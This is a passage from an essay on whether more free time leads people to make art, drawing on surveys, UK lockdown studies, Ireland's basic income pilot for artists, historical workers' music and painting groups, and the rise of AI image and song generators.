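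Cost seems to matter more to audiences than to people who make art. ArtsHub's *Cost a growing factor preventing arts participation, Creative Australia’s national survey reveals* reports that Creative Australia, the Australian government's arts agency, found that cost increasingly affects what people can afford to attend. Drawing requires only a pencil and paper, though a kiln or a studio costs much more.

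A British survey from the spring of 2020 found little sign that lack of space or caring for children also kept people from making art. During the first ten weeks of lockdown, people in overcrowded homes were as likely as others to do crafts, music, writing or digital art, and so were people living with children. Parents were less likely to read for pleasure. The survey recorded only whether people had done each activity at all, so parents may still have had much less time for these activities.

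### Countries and age groups with more free time

Countries with short working hours tend to have more amateur artists. In a 2013 European Commission survey, about 38 per cent of people across the European Union said they had sung, danced, painted, written or done something similar in the past year. The share was highest in the Nordic countries and among the lowest in Italy and Bulgaria.

Danes and Swedes work shorter years than Italians or Bulgarians. They are also richer than Bulgarians, have generally had more schooling, and can join well-funded clubs and evening classes. Shorter hours and these other advantages mostly occur in the same countries, so a comparison of fewer than thirty countries can't separate their effects. Places with similar hours can also differ widely in how many people make art. *By All Means, the Arts* (Pelz, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of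 adults in the American Midwest made or performed art in 2022, but only 41 per cent in the South, although the same federal overtime law applies in both.

Age groups within one country provide a better test, because older people have far more leisure. The hours below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025). The shares come from Pelz and colleagues, who used a shorter list of activities than the one that produced the 52 per cent:

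| Age | Leisure and sport, hours a day, 2024 | Made or performed art in the past year, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 34 | 4.3 | 42.9% |
| 35 to 44 | 3.8 | 42.8% |
| 45 to 54 | 4.3 | 40.2% |
| 55 to 64 | 5.3 | 39.5% |
| 65 to 74 | 6.5 | 42.8% |
| 75 and over | 7.6 | 38.3% |

People aged 65 to 74 have 72 per cent more leisure than people aged 35 to 44, yet the same share of them make art. The share rises by about three percentage points after 64, which suggests a few people may take up something new when they retire. Older generations also had less education, and illness stops some people from playing music or sewing, so the table may understate how much free time would increase art-making among healthy people.

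On days when they do arts and crafts, people aged 65 and over spend 178 minutes on them, compared with 107 for those aged 35 to 44. Bone and colleagues also found that people over 65 were somewhat more likely than those of working age to do something connected with the arts on a given day. Extra time seems to have a greater effect on people who already have a hobby than on people who don't.

Unemployed people have even more free time but appear to be less involved in the arts. In England, 66 per cent of people who had never worked or were long-term unemployed took part in or attended an arts activity in person in 2025/26, compared with 92 per cent of senior managers and professionals. These figures include reading and cinema visits, and the two groups differ in income and schooling as well as in free time. In the British lockdown survey, having a job made no difference to whether people did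 any of the arts activities, once researchers allowed for education and income.

### The lockdowns of 2020

In the spring of 2020, millions of British employees stayed at home on most of their pay while pubs, gyms and cinemas were closed. In late May, Mak, Fluharty and Fancourt asked 19,384 adults how their arts engagement compared with before the pandemic (*Predictors and Impact of Arts Engagement During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2021). The question covered reading and listening to music as well as making things. Sixty-two per cent were doing about the same, 22 per cent more and 16 per cent less.

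When the researchers asked again in June and July, as the rules eased, about half of those who had increased their activity, or about 11 in every 100 people, had kept it up or increased it further. Follow-up studies of the same survey had similar results. *Comparisons of home-based arts engagement across three national lockdowns* (Mak, Bu and Fancourt, 2022) found that one person in four did more during the first lockdown and one in six did less. *Longitudinal changes in home-based arts engagement* (Bu, Mak and colleagues, 2022) followed 29,147 people for 22 weeks and found little change in 64.4 per cent of them.

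Some details support the time explanation. Keyworkers, such as nurses and supermarket staff, mostly kept working, and they were less likely than others to do crafts or writing and less likely to have increased their activity. People who had lost work were about one and a half times as likely as others to have done more rather than the same amount. They were also about one and a half times as likely to have done less, although that estimate just missed the cut-off for statistical significance. Losing work seems to have changed people's habits in both directions.

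Education mattered at least as much. Graduates were 11 percentage points more likely to do crafts than people with no qualifications beyond those taken at 16, and 17 points more likely to write or make digital art, such as photographs or films.

During the lockdowns, choirs and bands could not meet, schools closed and people were frightened, which would have reduced art-making. But people also had fewer other ways to spend an evening. The survey recruited volunteers, of whom about 70 per cent had degrees and 75 per cent were women. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but people who enjoy the arts may still have been more willing to take part. Even so, with jobs paused for many and most entertainment outside the home shut, most people made no more art than before.

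### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has tested what happens when people who already make art get a secure income. From August 2022 to February 2026 the government paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year. Officials checked that applicants were eligible, and software then chose among them at random (Ní Aodha, *Weekly income of €325 for 2,000 artists will ‘set Ireland apart’*). About 8,200 people entered the draw, according to King's College London. A control group of 996 artists who were not chosen received €650 a year for filling in the same surveys as the recipients every six months.

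After a year, artists receiving the basic income spent almost eight hours a week more on their practice than the control group, according to Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists*. Less than half of the extra time, about three and a half hours, went on making art. More than two hours went on research and experimentation, over an hour on management and administration, and about half an hour on training.

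After two years, the gap in creative work between recipients and the control group had grown to 11 hours a week, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*. Novara Media reports that recipients had also made 3.9 more pieces of work in the previous six months and worked 3.5 fewer hours a week outside the arts. Thirty-one per cent of recipients could support themselves through arts work alone, against 22 per cent of the control group, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The payment was €325 a week, so each additional hour of creative work cost the state about €30.

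The lottery makes this much stronger evidence than most studies of free time, because chance decided who received the money. The hours are less certain. Recipients gave up only 3.5 hours of other work but reported 11 more hours of practice, so the other 7.5 must have come from elsewhere, such as leisure or time spent looking for work. They also estimated their own hours, and they knew the results would affect whether the payments continued. People who lost the draw may have felt discouraged and worked less, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

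The government's cost-benefit analysis put the benefits of the pilot at more than €100 million. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport reports a return of €1.31 per euro in 2023, rising to €1.75 in 2025. Most of the benefit is the monetary value economists placed on the artists' improved wellbeing, which is reasonable to count but doesn't come back to the state in taxes.

In October 2025 the Irish government announced that its Basic Income for the Arts scheme would become permanent. The scheme will pay 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years and then choose a different 2,000 (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). More than 10,000 people applied by the deadline in May 2026. Officials told 780 of them in mid-October that they had been accepted, and another 450 in November (Loughlin, 2026, *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’*).

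Officials had chosen 1,247 people for basic income funding by early December. They will fill the remaining places after deciding all the appeals from rejected applicants, so some artists will wait until 2027 for their first payment, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). Officials had turned down 150 of 166 appeals. The 2027 budget includes €34.4 million for a full year of payments, according to Casey's *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (2026).

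The scheme can't show what everyone else would do with the same money. The pilot chose from people who worked in the arts, and the new version is open only to professional artists with an active practice. They already had the training, the tools and the wish to make art, but lacked paid time. About one Irish adult in 500 entered the 2022 draw. If every adult received the money and only those entrants made more art, each adding 11 hours a week, the average Irish adult would spend about 80 more seconds a week making art.

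That calculation is too pessimistic if many people gave up on art because they couldn't afford it. Someone who gave up the cello at 22 to train as an accountant could not have applied, and might respond much as the artists did. But ordinary people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month in the American trial worked only slightly less.

### Lessons, company and long afternoons

Pelz and colleagues cite research which found that arts lessons are the strongest predictor of whether Americans take part in the arts later in life. Parents who pay for piano lessons probably also own a piano and play music at home, so some of the link may come from the family. Still, it makes sense that people rarely spend free time on something they were never taught. Adults can learn too, but only 11.8 per cent of Americans took an art class or lesson in 2022. The share was 25.5 per cent among people aged 18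 to 24 and 8.7 per cent among those aged 65 to 74, who have much more time for classes.

A whole day off, which many of the Belgian staff preferred, also suits creative hobbies better than shorter days. Americans who took a class for pleasure on a given day in 2024 spent 119 minutes in it, about as long as people spend on a craft, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A clerk who gets home 45 minutes earlier every day gains nearly four hours a week, but never two hours at once. With Fridays off, she could fit in a morning class and a long afternoon session. Writing may fit into shorter gaps, since people who wrote for pleasure spent about an hour and a half on it.

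Whether people take part in the arts alone or with others is harder to measure. Half of the Americans who did something connected with the arts did it alone, and 60 per cent did it in their own homes. The share who did it with other people fell from 57 per cent in 2003 to 41 per cent in 2021, and was 49 per cent in 2023. Bone and colleagues suggest that cuts in arts funding may have contributed to the decline, along with the pandemic.

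Working people have often made art together despite having very little leisure. In Victorian Britain, mill and colliery owners bought instruments and paid for teachers, and men who worked 55 or 60 hours a week filled thousands of brass bands. In 1934 a group of miners in Ashington, Northumberland, took an evening class in art appreciation with the Workers' Educational Association, a charity that teaches adults. Their lecturer, Robert Lyon, soon had them painting instead of looking at slides. Most of them worked full-time at the pits, and the group met for about fifty years.

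The German workers' choirs are better evidence that free time leads people to make art. Their national federation grew from around 100,000 members before the First World War, when ten-hour days were still common, to several hundred thousand by the late 1920s, after the eight-hour day was introduced. But unions and the Social Democratic Party had set up the clubs before the shorter day arrived, so workers already had somewhere to sing when they gained free evenings.

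During the Depression, the American government provided several of these conditions at once. From 1935 to 1943, its Federal Art Project paid artists a wage and opened more than 100 community art centres, many of which offered free classes. These examples are all successes that historians chose to record, and many evening classes must have closed after one winter. Even so, they show that people with long working hours will make art if they have a teacher, a room and friends who do it too.

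### Pictures and songs from AI

Even with more free time, people may lack the skill to make art, and AI tools could remove that barrier. In the week after OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures, according to the company. Suno, which turns a typed description into a song, reported in November 2025 that nearly 100 million people had made music with it.

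These numbers are far larger than the number of people who paint or compose, but they are a poor measure of time spent. Five or six pictures take a few minutes each to request. Whether that counts as making art depends partly on the definition. Someone who spends an evening rewriting lyrics and rejecting forty versions of a chorus clearly has a creative hobby, but someone who asks for a funny birthday song probably doesn't.

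Studies of people who write or make pictures give some support to the hope that AI draws people into making art. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) followed more than 50,000 users of an online art-sharing site. Those who adopted image generators posted about 25 per cent more work, and viewers were more likely to mark it as a favourite. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were more alike. People who get a better result on their first attempt may be more likely to try again.

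Other experiments suggest the opposite. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave more than 3,500 people writing and brainstorming tasks, some with help from AI. People did better with AI, but felt less motivated and more bored when they moved on to a task without it. The tasks resembled office work, such as writing an email, so the effect may be weaker in a hobby. Still, the finding is worrying for anyone who hopes AI will lead people to learn an instrument, because practice is slow and AI can produce music immediately.

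None of these studies followed ordinary people for long enough to see whether they took up a hobby or dropped one. The diaries that Bone and colleagues used show no fall in arts and crafts or writing by 2023, when the diaries end. The popular image generators were about a year old then, and the tools have improved greatly since.

The popularity of chess is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people enjoy doing things that machines do better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and 25 years later Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. Most amateur artists work at home, and many have no audience to lose. A hobby poet who wants readers has more reason to worry, because her poems compete for attention with however many a machine can write.
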